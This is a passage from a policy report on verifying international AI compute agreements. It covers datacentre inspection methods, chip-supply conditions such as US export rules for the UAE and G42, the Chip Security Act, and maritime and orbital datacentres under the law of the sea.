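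The location of that datacentre would also affect H's power to block the inspection. If it were in H, the government could close it along with the rest of the campus. If it were elsewhere, the developer would have to send its most valuable files abroad. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) discusses a neutral site as one possibility. A site in a third country would free the inspectors from H's control but make them depend on another host.

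### Monitoring the network

Thousands of chips training a large model must exchange data constantly, so inspectors could monitor the cables between them. A network tap would copy the traffic, and a sealed computer would compare the copy with the operator's declarations without anyone reading it. Baker and colleagues think that taps could be added to existing chips, though the strongest versions would need redesigned equipment. In 2025, suitable taps still had to be designed or found, and there was no proven way to confirm from the traffic that a cluster had done only what its operator claimed.

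A related design puts a secure processor beside each chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anybody tampers with it. The processor could control which other chips the chip communicates with, or save pieces of its memory for checking. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. A host might reasonably worry about equipment that can disable its datacentre, particularly if a rival government helped to build the equipment.

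Inspectors could instead limit the network's speed without reading the data it carries. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group but very slow ones to the outside. If the outside connection carried 10 megabits a second, a group could generate 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second using only about a third of that capacity. But to train a model together, the groups would have to exchange updates to its weights. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, one full update would take more than 18 days to send.

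This limit is attractive because it requires no access to code. But developers keep finding ways to train with less communication. If they compressed each update a hundredfold, it would take about four and a half hours to send. Some training methods also let each group run independently for long periods between updates. Inspectors would probably have to tighten the limit as these methods improved, and a very tight limit would interfere with legitimate services that handle images or video.

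### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Inspectors can check a chip's location without entering the building. Servers at known locations send the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 400 km from the server. The operator can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but it cannot make the signal travel faster.

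The main weakness is that someone could extract the chip's secret key and put it in another device, which would then answer from the declared site while the real chip ran somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on these checks. The location estimate may also be too imprecise for countries that are small or close together, since a 400 km circle around Abu Dhabi includes Qatar and part of Iran.

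A location check could show inspectors that chips had left H, which would be very useful if H had closed the campus, but it would not show what the remaining chips were doing.

### Which methods are ready

Inspectors could use some of these methods immediately, while others depend on equipment that nobody had built when the 2024 and 2025 studies appeared. Engineers may have made progress since then.

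| Method | State of development in 2024–25 | Does it need entry to the building? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and cameras | Available | Yes |
| Staff interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Available, but of uncertain effectiveness | Not always |
| Power meters | Meters exist, but methods for inferring the work from their readings are unproven | Yes, unless outside cables are enough |
| Slow outside connections | Possible with minor changes to existing equipment | Yes, to install and check them |
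| Network taps and secure processors | Designs and early research | Yes, to install and check them |
| Re-running declared work | Researchers had tested parts of it on small models | Not for the re-run, but inspectors must check that the log covers every chip |
| Location checks | Early forms, not secure enough against a determined state | No, if the chips already have the feature |

Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on datacentre computing, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic and thought many agreements could work even if governments needed them very soon. They seem to disagree mainly because they expect inspectors to get different amounts of access. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspection can often replace missing technology. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that the rules may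 have to cover secret military and intelligence work, where governments would be least willing to let inspectors in.

An early agreement would therefore depend more on people entering the building than a later one would, giving H more opportunities to obstruct inspectors. Better instruments would reduce the number of visits, but H would still have to let somebody install most of them, ideally before the campus opened.

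Interviews could be a useful substitute in the meantime. Many engineers at an offshore campus will be foreigners who can speak to inspectors outside H, though they may know only a small part of the operation. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, while Baker and colleagues are less sure because a violating state might use only a few loyal staff.

### How managed access changes the meaning of a refusal

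If a treaty doesn't protect secrets, many honest hosts may refuse inspection, so other governments learn little from each refusal. Managed access should make honest hosts refuse less often, which would make a refusal stronger evidence of a violation.

Suppose that 5 per cent of hosts are violating the treaty and that 80 per cent of violators refuse inspection. Of 1,000 hosts, 50 are violators and 40 of those refuse. Suppose also that, without managed access, 20 per cent of the 950 compliant hosts refuse. That adds 190 refusals, so only 40 of the 230 refusing hosts, or about 17 per cent, are violators. If managed access reduces refusals among compliant hosts to 2 per cent, only 19 of them refuse, and the share of refusing hosts that are violators rises to 40 in 59, or about 68 per cent.

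These percentages are assumptions, and the result changes a great deal with them:

| Situation | Violators that refuse | Compliant hosts that refuse | Chance that a refusing host is a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection for secrets | 80% | 20% | 17% |
| Managed access | 80% | 2% | 68% |
| Managed access, but violators prefer to admit inspectors and deceive them | 20% | 2% | 34% |
| Hosts fear attack | 80% | 50% | 8% |

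The third row, in which only 20 per cent of violators refuse, is the most worrying, because violators would know that a refusal looked suspicious. Israel accepted visits to Dimona and deceived the visitors. In this case, 40 of the 971 hosts that admitted inspectors would still be violators, about 4 per cent, which is barely below the 5 per cent among all hosts. Accepting an inspection would then be almost no evidence of compliance until the inspectors had made their own measurements.

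The last row is closer to the argument over Iran. If many compliant hosts would also close their sites during a bombing campaign, a refusal at such a time is weak evidence of non-compliance. The evidence is stronger if the host also refuses measures that endanger nobody, such as remote meter readings or interviews in another country.

The chance that a refusing host is violating the treaty also depends on how common violations are. If only 1 per cent of hosts were violators, a refusal under managed access would imply about a 29 per cent chance of violation instead of 68. Other governments could reasonably treat that as grounds for closer monitoring, but it would be a poor basis for punishing the host as a proven violator.

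## Inspection as a condition of chip supply

A supplier state can get its officials into foreign datacentres without a multilateral treaty by making visits a condition of buying its chips. The buyer agrees to admit them, and sometimes the host government gives assurances too. Nuclear exporters have set similar conditions since the 1950s, and American officials already visit foreign buyers of other sensitive goods.

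### Nuclear supply agreements

When the United States began exporting research reactors in the 1950s, its agreements let American inspectors check that buyers used them peacefully. It handed most of this work to the IAEA during the 1960s but kept some rights in reserve. Under section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act, as amended in 1978, a country without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities before it can receive American reactors or fuel. The United States can demand its exports back if the buyer explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement.

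Many supply agreements also provide for "fallback safeguards", which require the two governments to arrange equivalent checks between themselves if the IAEA stops applying safeguards. The terms depend partly on how much the buyer needs the deal. India, which already had nuclear weapons and its own reactors, accepted only a duty to consult and agree on "appropriate verification measures" in its 2008 agreement with the United States. The UAE had no nuclear plants when it signed its agreement in 2009, and it gave up uranium enrichment and plutonium separation.

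A supplier may be unable to enforce a right to inspect goods once it has delivered them. In 1959 Norway sold Israel 20 tonnes of heavy water, which the Dimona reactor needed to run, and obtained the right to check that Israel used it peacefully. Norwegian officials inspected it once, in 1961, before the reactor was operating. When Norway asked to inspect it again in 1987, Israel refused and eventually returned about half of it instead.

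A buyer that rejects a supplier's inspection terms may find another supplier. The United States had promised fuel for India's Tarapur power station, but a 1978 law made further deliveries depend on safeguards at all of India's nuclear plants. India refused, and France took over the fuel supply in the early 1980s. Tarapur itself stayed under IAEA safeguards, but the American condition did not open any other plant to inspection. In 1992 the main exporters, who coordinate their rules in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, agreed to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear material, which made it harder for buyers to avoid the condition by switching suppliers.

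### End-use checks

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, runs end-use checks. Its officials may visit a buyer before BIS decides on a licence, or afterwards to confirm that the goods' location and use match the licence. About a dozen export control officers posted abroad carry out many of these visits.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) explains why checks fail. Sometimes officials cannot find the company at its stated address, or the company cannot produce the goods. In other cases, the host government does not answer the request for a check or refuses to schedule it promptly.

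BIS cannot force a host government to cooperate, so it restricts the company. If BIS has been unable to check a company, it can add that company to its Unverified List. Exporters then cannot use licence exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship certain goods without an individual licence, for shipments to that company. They must also get a signed statement from the company before shipping goods that need no licence. The Entity List is more severe, because exporters need a licence for any goods specified in the company's entry, and BIS often refuses it.

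Since October 2022 BIS has been able to put a company on the Entity List because its government persistently prevented a check, even if the company did nothing wrong. According to a law-firm note, *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*, BIS generally starts the process of adding a company to the Unverified List if the host government's inaction has prevented a check for 60 days, and the company goes onto the Entity List after another 60 days without a check. A committee of officials from several departments can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove it.

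If H blocked a visit to the operator's campus, the operator could lose its chip supply because of a decision it did not make. It would therefore have a strong reason to lobby H's government to allow the visit.

### China's control over American visits

American officials visit Chinese companies under a 2004 understanding between the two governments. China's Ministry of Commerce arranges and accompanies the visits, so it can delay one without formally refusing it. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, told Export Compliance Daily (2022) that the ministry routinely "constrained" the visits and sometimes allowed only half a day for each.

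Half a day may be enough to find a machine tool and read its serial number, but it would be very little time to inspect a large datacentre. A single inspector with four hours to open the random sample of 300 servers described earlier would have 48 seconds for each.

The 2022 policy seems to have produced results quickly. On 7 October, BIS added 31 Chinese companies and institutions to the Unverified List, including the chipmaker Yangtze Memory and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* notes that the second 60-day period began that day for companies already on the list. In December, BIS removed 27 names after completing its checks. It moved nine Russian companies, whose government was still preventing visits, to the Entity List.

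The threat to Chinese companies' supplies was probably one reason the ministry cooperated. The timing does not prove this, because the pandemic had also delayed visits and China was relaxing its Covid restrictions that December. Russia had much less reason to cooperate, because the United States had already cut off most technology exports to it after the invasion of Ukraine.

### The 2024 programme for approved datacentres

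In October 2024 BIS offered foreign datacentres a faster route to American chips. An operator that passed a detailed review could become a "validated end user" and receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The terms in the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) come closer to the inspection of a datacentre than anything in the older rules:

| Stage | What the operator must provide |
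|---|---|
| Application | Current and potential customers, network design, security plans, and the amount of computing each use requires |
| Approval | Agreement to on-site reviews by American officials, and conditions that may include limits on computing for certain customers |
| Every six months | An inventory of the chips, a description of how the computing capacity is being used, and a list of customers |

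The reviews were meant to detect misuse of the computing capacity as well as missing chips. An operator could move chips within the country only between its own approved sites. In June 2026, the text of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, still required approved operators to accept on-site reviews.

The introduction to the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 rule says that the host government of an interested company will also need to give the Commerce and State Departments assurances about the safe use of the technology. The bureau's announcement is less definite, saying that the requirements "may include" such assurances. A host government that had given them would find it politically harder to turn away a review team, though the rule does not specify that it must promise entry.

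There is little evidence of how the programme would work in practice. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found no Gulf company that had joined. Chavez suggests that the requirements may have been too strict, or that governments preferred to negotiate individual terms for important projects. A developer that can get a special deal from Washington has little reason to apply for a programme that requires reports every six months.

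### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, in January 2025. The rule required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for close allies. An official notice, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, describes two new authorisations for datacentre operators. The "universal" authorisation would have let a company from the United States or a close ally build in many countries under a single approval, but limited how much of its capacity it could place in each. The "national" authorisation was for operators building in a particular country.

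The rule would have attached American conditions to the chips in many more datacentres. But in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. The law firm Covington pointed out in July 2026 that the government had never legally rescinded the rule. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), the head of BIS told Congress that month that the administration no longer planned a replacement and would pursue other rules.

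In practice, BIS enforces the licence requirement for the most advanced chips mainly on sales to certain groups of countries, including China and most of the Middle East, and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Most other buyers need no licence unless the exporter knows of a prohibited use. A campus in France, Japan or Malaysia can therefore usually receive American chips without a licence, so BIS cannot make admitting inspectors a licence condition. BIS could still request an end-use check there and restrict the buyer if the buyer failed the check.

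### Conditions for sales to China in 2026

In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export to confirm they are no more powerful than the rule allows. The exporter must certify that the sales will not cause shortages for American customers, and shipments of each type to China may not exceed half the volume sold in the United States. The Chinese buyer must show that it screens its customers and prevents unauthorised remote use.

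These conditions rely mainly on tests and certificates instead of visits. This avoids much of the difficulty with the Ministry of Commerce, because the laboratory is in the United States, where China cannot refuse entry. But the tests show only what a chip can do, not what a Chinese company does with it after delivery.

The buyer's government can also turn down the whole bargain. Chinese customs officials held up H200 imports early in 2026, while Beijing was encouraging companies to buy domestic chips.

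### The July 2026 rule for the United Arab Emirates

The UAE needed licences for advanced chips throughout 2025. In November the Commerce Department let G42 and the Saudi company Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them.

A new rule took effect on 10 July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) keeps the licence requirement for chips sent to the UAE in general but frees three groups of recipients from it:

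| Recipient | Licence-free chips |
|---|---|
| Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes, with no end date |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, and their subsidiaries | Yes, with no end date |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes, until 6 April 2027 |

The exemption does not cover state-owned companies or government contractors unless BIS lists them by name. Other companies can apply to join the list, and the Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days. Covington notes that BIS still bases the licence requirement for the most powerful chips on the text of the AI Diffusion Rule, which it otherwise does not enforce.

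According to the rule's introduction, G42 and Core42 must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their status. The codified text, in the Export Administration Regulations' *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740*, simply ends their exemption on that date unless BIS announces otherwise. (A law-firm note by Egan, Leiter and colleagues, in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, gives 10 April, but the official date is the 6th, exactly 270 days after the rule took effect.)

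Morgan Lewis observes that the rule does not define an American company. A new American headquarters might be enough, or BIS might require American owners. In September 2026 G42's executives were exploring the sale of a majority stake to American companies but had made no final decision, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

### What access the United States has kept in the Gulf

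The July rule gives American officials no express right to enter an Emirati datacentre that receives chips without a licence. It also makes the UAE's approved American companies and government agencies eligible for the Strategic Trade Authorization licence exception. Buyers who use that exception for military goods must agree in writing to American end-use checks. Approved buyers of AI chips don't need the exception, so they don't have to make that promise.

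BIS still has some influence. It keeps an export control officer in the UAE who can ask for a visit, and if the visit doesn't happen, it can remove the company from the approved list or use the 2022 policy. The separate restrictions on prohibited uses and users also still apply despite the exemption. But the published terms do not include a promise by Emirati operators to accept visits.

American access to the chips that G42 bought earlier is less clear. Chavez reported in October 2025 that licences for both the UAE and Saudi Arabia were expected to require logs, the ability to audit them, and American inspection rights. If the November licences did contain these terms, the July rule may have ended them for G42, because American export regulations release exporters from licence conditions once the same goods no longer need a licence. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI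 a Lifeline* (2026) concludes that G42 can now buy chips without the earlier security conditions, and that the American government has less visibility and legal authority as a result.

Two other arrangements with G42 provide some oversight, but neither replaces a government's right to inspect. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, and the two companies signed an agreement, with input from both governments, to follow American export rules and prevent diversion. A joint committee is supposed to meet every quarter to check compliance, and Microsoft can take disputes to arbitration in London. The companies have not published the agreement, and Chavez thinks it covers only the systems Microsoft runs inside G42's buildings.

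The second arrangement is G42's own monitoring plan. In February 2026 G42 announced that it intended to build a system that would continuously verify where its American chips were, who controlled them and whether their use was authorised. Jacob Helberg, an American under secretary of state, told Congress that this could give policymakers "total transparency", but also described it as a pilot "on a voluntary basis" (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). In April G42 and its partners were still "exploring" the system, according to a State Department statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), so TNW seems premature in writing as though G42 had already built it. The secure computing environment in which G42 plans to run the chips was already operating.

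Saudi Arabia did not receive the UAE's exemption, so Humain still needs licences, and its November conditions presumably still apply. Al Majalla's *Buying a brain* reports that the negotiations covered American supervision of how the chips operate at Saudi sites. The agreed terms are not public, and Chavez found no government-to-government security agreement for Humain like the framework for the Emirati campus.

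| Arrangement | Known terms on access or monitoring | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's agreement with G42 | Joint committee and arbitration, with the full text unpublished | Apparently limited to systems that Microsoft runs |
| November 2025 licence for G42 | Security and reporting requirements, unpublished | May have lapsed in July |
| G42's monitoring plan | Continuous information on where chips are and how they are used | Voluntary, with no confirmed completion |
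| July 2026 rule for the UAE | No express duty to admit inspectors | In force, but ends for G42 in April 2027 |
| November 2025 licence for Humain | Security and reporting requirements, unpublished | Presumably still applies |

G42's position could change again in April. If its exemption expires and it has to apply for approval, BIS will have another opportunity to ask for inspection rights. If it becomes an American company and keeps the exemption, BIS may not ask for any.

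### Bills requiring chip location checks

Some members of Congress want chips' locations to be verifiable remotely, so that the supplier state would depend less on visits. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a group led by Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a version in the House. As introduced, the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that export-controlled AI chips have a means of location verification before they go abroad. Companies with export licences would have to tell the department's Bureau of Industry and Security if they learned that a chip had moved to another place or user, or that somebody had tampered with it.

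Congress does not appear to have enacted this requirement as of December 2026. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and supporters would then have to reintroduce any unfinished bill. Nvidia opposes compulsory tracking, but in December 2025 it said it had developed optional software that could let customers confirm which country their chips were in.

A location law would give S some information about the campus in H even if H refused to admit inspectors. H could still order the operator to block the chips' location messages. If the messages stopped, S would know that something had changed at the campus, but not whether the chips had moved or H had cut the connection. The law would also do little about chips already in use, since most of its requirements would apply to new exports.

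### Leverage before and after delivery

The supplier state has most leverage when the buyer has paid for land, power and buildings but has no chips to put in them. Suppose S agrees to supply the half a million chips for the campus in H in five equal annual lots, and H stops admitting S's officials at some point:

| Chips delivered before H refuses | Chips S can still withhold | 90-day runs on 100,000 chips that the campus could complete in a year |
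|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 400,000 | 4 |
| 300,000 | 200,000 | 12 |
| 500,000 | None from this order | 20 |

S has the most leverage when H has the least computing capacity to misuse. But even the first lot is enough for the 100,000-chip training run described earlier. S could reduce this risk by sending smaller lots and requiring an inspection before each one. The 35,000 chips approved for G42 in November 2025 would fill a datacentre of about 100 MW, which is too small to train the most advanced models, according to the Carnegie study.

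Once the chips have arrived, S can still refuse replacements, technical support and software updates. The operator will eventually need all of these, and will want the next generation of chips within a few years, so S has influence over an operator that plans to stay in business. S has much less influence over one that wants to complete a single prohibited run, because existing machines can work for months on old software. Withholding security updates would also expose any hospital or bank that used the same datacentre to attack.

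Small expansions can weaken the conditions too. Chavez describes an operator that starts with 100,000 licensed chips and then adds a few thousand more, along with extra cooling and another building. Each change seems minor, so officials never review the enlarged site as a whole. A licence could prevent this by requiring a new inspection whenever the site's electrical power passes a set level.

S keeps more control if its own companies run the machines. Under the preliminary deal that Chavez describes, up to 400,000 of the 500,000 chips sent to the UAE each year would go to projects run by American companies, and only 100,000 to G42. Even after delivery, Washington could order an American operator to produce records or shut down a customer's work. It would have much less power over the datacentres with Nvidia chips that Humain, a Saudi company, plans to own and operate.

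The buyer may also gain leverage over the supplier. The UAE says it is ahead of schedule on a pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and Gulf money helps finance American AI companies. Chavez warns that dependence on this money could influence American export decisions. If the United States stopped chip sales over a refused inspection, it would risk some of that investment as well as its own companies' revenue.

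### Competition from Chinese chips

An inspection condition works best if the buyer cannot get suitable chips elsewhere. American suppliers are still in a strong position, because Chinese companies make less powerful AI chips and cannot yet export them in the numbers a gigawatt campus needs. But Chavez warned in 2025 that the United States' chance to set terms might be ending, and that Huawei and other Chinese companies would not wait for Washington to decide.

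A Chinese chip could weaken the condition even if it were worse than Nvidia's best. H might accept a slower campus and a larger electricity bill to keep American officials out. H could also use a Chinese offer to negotiate weaker terms with the United States, without accepting the offer. Changing suppliers would still be expensive, because engineers would have to adapt software written for Nvidia's hardware, and H could not easily combine its existing chips with the new ones in a single large cluster.

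China would presumably set its own conditions. If the United States and China competed for customers by demanding less access, neither would learn much about the datacentres it supplied. Nuclear exporters faced the same temptation and agreed on common conditions of supply. A similar agreement between chip suppliers would need to include both countries.

### Whose interests the inspections serve

American export conditions exist mainly to keep chips and computing power from China and hostile military users. An international treaty might instead limit the size of training runs, regardless of who carried them out. If OpenAI exceeded such a limit at a datacentre in the UAE, it might not breach any American export condition. A visiting BIS official could confirm that every chip was present and find no violation.

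BIS officials also report to the US government, which could keep the findings secret or use them selectively. Other treaty members would have to trust a state whose companies own much of the equipment and might be violating the treaty. China would be particularly unlikely to accept American visits as proof that American companies were complying.

The supplier can also waive its conditions for reasons unrelated to safety. The July rule cites the UAE's military cooperation against Iran and its large investments in the United States. Just Security argues that Washington received no visible new security commitments in return, and that the change may help China reach American chips through datacentres in the Gulf. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee in August 2026 raised similar concerns. It also criticised investments in a Trump family cryptocurrency business by firms linked to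 Sheikh Tahnoon, the Emirati national security adviser who chairs G42. Helberg had earlier denied that the investments bought access to chips, and TNW notes that there has been no finding of improper conduct.

Supplier conditions could still be useful to an international regime despite these problems. S could require buyers to admit an international inspectorate instead of S's own officials, as nuclear exporters require IAEA safeguards. S would still control the supply of chips, but the inspectors would answer to all the regime's members. S's own companies would have to accept the same condition at home and abroad, because otherwise the arrangement would only restrict its customers.

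### Host governments' objections

Some objections repeat the general arguments about sovereignty, but others are specific to the chip trade. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 lets the US government obtain customers' records that American companies store abroad. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reports that the UAE and other countries saw the law as a threat to their control over data. A host that already dislikes this power may be reluctant to let the same government collect customer lists through an export licence.

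Governments also worry about what the supplier might build into the hardware. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' proposals for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any hidden means of access or remote control. China had commercial reasons to discourage purchases of American chips, but its concern had some basis, because a host cannot easily verify that a feature designed to report location does nothing else.

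The conditions can also seem arbitrary. Chavez found that Washington rarely explained why it restricted one country more than another, which annoyed even close partners under the AI Diffusion Rule. After July 2026, Saudi Arabia could reasonably ask why its national AI company needed licences when G42 did not. Just Security predicts that Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states will seek the same treatment. If they get it, the United States will have given up more opportunities to require inspections in the region.

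Investors have a more practical objection to permissions that expire. A gigawatt campus takes years to build and pay for, but G42's exemption lasts less than nine months. TNW suggests that American ownership would give the company more lasting access to chips. That would be a large concession by the UAE, which would lose control of its leading AI company in return for equipment. Washington could then give orders to G42, but the Emirati government would still decide whether American officials could enter the country and reach the campus.

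## Datacentres at sea and in orbit

A company could try to avoid host states by putting its datacentre under water, on a ship or on a satellite. It would still rarely escape every government, because the law of the sea and space law give some state authority over almost every structure, ship and satellite. That state can usually refuse inspectors, much as a host state on land can:

| Location | Governing rule | State that can refuse |
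|---|---|---|
| Seabed or moorings within 12 nautical miles of the coast | Article 2, UN Convention on the Law of the Sea | Coastal state |
| Platform in an exclusive economic zone, up to 200 nautical miles out | Article 60, same convention | Coastal state |
| Ship on the high seas | Articles 92 and 110, same convention | Flag state, where the ship is registered |
| Satellite in orbit | Article VIII, Outer Space Treaty | State of registry |

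The United States has never joined the 1982 sea convention but accepts parts of it as customary law, according to Ahlström (2005) in *The Proliferation Security Initiative*.

### What companies have built so far

The datacentres that companies have put at sea and in orbit are tiny next to a gigawatt campus, although some of the plans are enormous:

| Project | Capacity | Last announced position |
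|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Project Natick, on the seabed off Orkney | 864 servers, 240 kW | Ran from 2018 to 2020, and Microsoft has since dropped the idea |
| Highlander, on the seabed off Hainan, China | A module of about 400 servers, added to earlier ones | Operating in 2025 |
| Highlander, on the seabed off Shanghai | 2.3 MW, with 24 MW planned | First phase built by October 2025 |
| Nautilus, on a barge at Stockton, California | About 7 MW | Opened in 2021 |
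| Mitsui O.S.K. Lines and Kinetics, on a converted ship in port | 20 to 73 MW | Planned for 2027 |
| Starcloud-1, an American satellite | One Nvidia H100 chip | Launched in November 2025 |
| Three-Body constellation, China | 12 satellites, together equal to a handful of H100s | Launched in May 2025 |
| Google's Project Suncatcher | Two prototype satellites | Launch planned by early 2027 |
| SpaceX's orbital datacentre | Up to a million satellites | Applied for an American licence in January 2026 |

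At Abilene's ratio of chips to power, the full 24 MW off Shanghai could run about 12,000 AI chips, and the largest version of the converted ship could run about 36,000. The 100,000-chip training run described earlier needs about 200 MW, and no project at sea or in orbit appears to have come near that by late 2026. Inspectors would therefore lose little today by ignoring these sites. A treaty meant to last for decades should still cover them, because a few large ships could change that within years.

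### In territorial waters

Under Article 2 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state is sovereign over its territorial sea, the seabed below and the air above. China therefore has the same power to allow or refuse inspection of a datacentre on the seabed off Shanghai as it has for one in the city.

Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through these waters, but passage must be continuous and expeditious, so a moored datacentre can't rely on it. The case is less clear for a ship that trains a model while passing through. Under Article 19, passage is not innocent if the ship engages in any activity with no direct bearing on passage, and the coastal state could argue that training is such an activity. It would have a much weaker case against a ship that only carried chips as cargo.

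Inspecting an undersea datacentre is physically difficult even if the coastal state agrees. Microsoft sealed its Orkney servers in a steel capsule filled with nitrogen, and nobody entered for two years. To look at the chips, somebody would have to shut the capsule down and lift it to the surface, and a reluctant government could easily object to the cost or danger. Inspectors would do better to count the chips before the operator closed the capsule and then put their own seals on the hatch. If the seals were intact years later, the count would still be valid.

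### On a platform in an exclusive economic zone

A coastal state has rights over resources and some other activities in its exclusive economic zone, but not full sovereignty. But Article 60 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives it the exclusive right to authorise and regulate installations built for economic purposes, and exclusive jurisdiction over them. A commercial datacentre on a platform almost certainly qualifies. Article 80 applies the same rule to installations on the continental shelf, which can extend beyond 200 nautical miles.

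The coastal state can therefore refuse inspection of a place that isn't its territory. If an AI treaty obliged members to open datacentres "on their territory", a member could build one on a platform 50 miles offshore and would not have to admit inspectors. The wording used in nuclear agreements, which covers territory, jurisdiction or control, would close this gap.

A foreign government's military platform is harder to classify, because it might serve no economic purpose and not interfere with the coastal state's rights. States disagree about whether such a platform needs the coastal state's permission. Article 59 provides only that they should settle conflicts over unassigned rights fairly, with no presumption for either side.

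It can be unclear which state has jurisdiction over a floating datacentre. Ships in the zone are generally under their flag state's jurisdiction, but the convention doesn't define a ship. Suppose a hull with working engines sits at anchor for five years, drawing power from a wind farm. The coastal state could call it an installation, while the operator could point to its certificate of registry and insist it was a ship. If neither government wanted inspectors aboard, each could refer them to the other. A treaty could prevent this by treating any vessel that computes in one zone for more than, say, 30 days as an installation, or by making both states answerable.

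### On a ship on the high seas

Under Article 92, only a ship's flag state has jurisdiction over it on the high seas, unless a treaty provides an exception. Article 110 lets a warship board a foreign merchant ship if it reasonably suspects that the ship is engaged in piracy, slave trading or unauthorised broadcasting, has no nationality, or actually has the same nationality as the warship. Training an AI model is not one of these grounds. States can add grounds by treaty, but these apply only to the ships of states that agree to them.

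In December 2002 a Spanish frigate stopped the freighter *So San* in the Arabian Sea and found 15 North Korean ballistic missiles under sacks of cement. Ahlström reports that Yemen, which had bought the missiles, protested, and that the United States released the ship because it had no clear authority to seize them. An AI inspectorate could face the same problem, because the power to board a datacentre ship would not include the power to stop a prohibited training run found on board.

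An operator can also choose its ship's flag. Article 92 forbids changing flags during a voyage unless ownership or registry really changes. This would do little to stop a company from re-registering its ship in a country outside the treaty. Flying no flag would expose the ship to boarding by any warship. A datacentre ship on non-commercial government service would have the strongest protection, because other states have no right to board it.

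### The American ship-boarding agreements

The *So San* affair helped prompt the Proliferation Security Initiative, an American-led effort begun in 2003 to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction. The United States then asked the main flag states to agree in advance to a fast boarding procedure. In early 2004, Panama had nearly 5,000 ocean-going ships on its register and Liberia about 1,500, according to the Arms Control Association. Both countries had a commercial reason to cooperate. *"Proliferation Security Initiative" for Searching Potential WMD Vessels* (2004) notes that Panamanian-flagged ships brought the most tonnage to American ports, followed by Liberian-flagged ships.

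The procedure is clearest in the U.S. Department of State's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Marshall Islands* (2004):

1. American officials meet a suspect ship that claims Marshallese nationality, outside every state's territorial sea.
2. They send the Marshallese maritime commissioner the ship's name and position and the basis for their suspicion.
3. The commissioner must acknowledge the request in writing immediately.
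4. If the ship is Marshallese, the government may search it, let the Americans do so, join them, or refuse.
5. If it doesn't respond within four hours of acknowledging the request, the Americans may board, check documents, question people and search.

The time limits differ between flag states:

| Flag state | Time limit | When it starts | If the flag state stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | Two hours | Acknowledgement | Boarding may go ahead |
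| Panama | Two hours | Receipt | Boarding may go ahead |
| Marshall Islands | Four hours | Acknowledgement | Boarding may go ahead |
| Mongolia | Two hours | Receipt | Boarding may go ahead |
| Bahamas | Two hours, to confirm nationality | The first request | No consent presumed |

Ahlström counts Panama's two hours from acknowledgement too, but they run from receipt under the U.S. Department of State's *U.S.-Panama Supplementary Arrangement on U.S. Coast Guard Assistance* (2002), whose drug-smuggling rules the two governments extended to weapons in 2004. The same is true under the U.S. Department of State's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Mongolia* (2007). If the clock starts only on acknowledgement, an official can delay it by not acknowledging the request, though that would breach the agreement. The Bahamas accepted less, since the U.S. Department of State's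 *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with the Bahamas* (2008) has no clause on silence. That agreement was still not in force in early 2011.

These agreements leave the flag state's veto in place, but an official must refuse within hours and for a particular ship. Silence counts as consent to a search only, and the flag state normally keeps the first right to decide what happens to the ship and its cargo.

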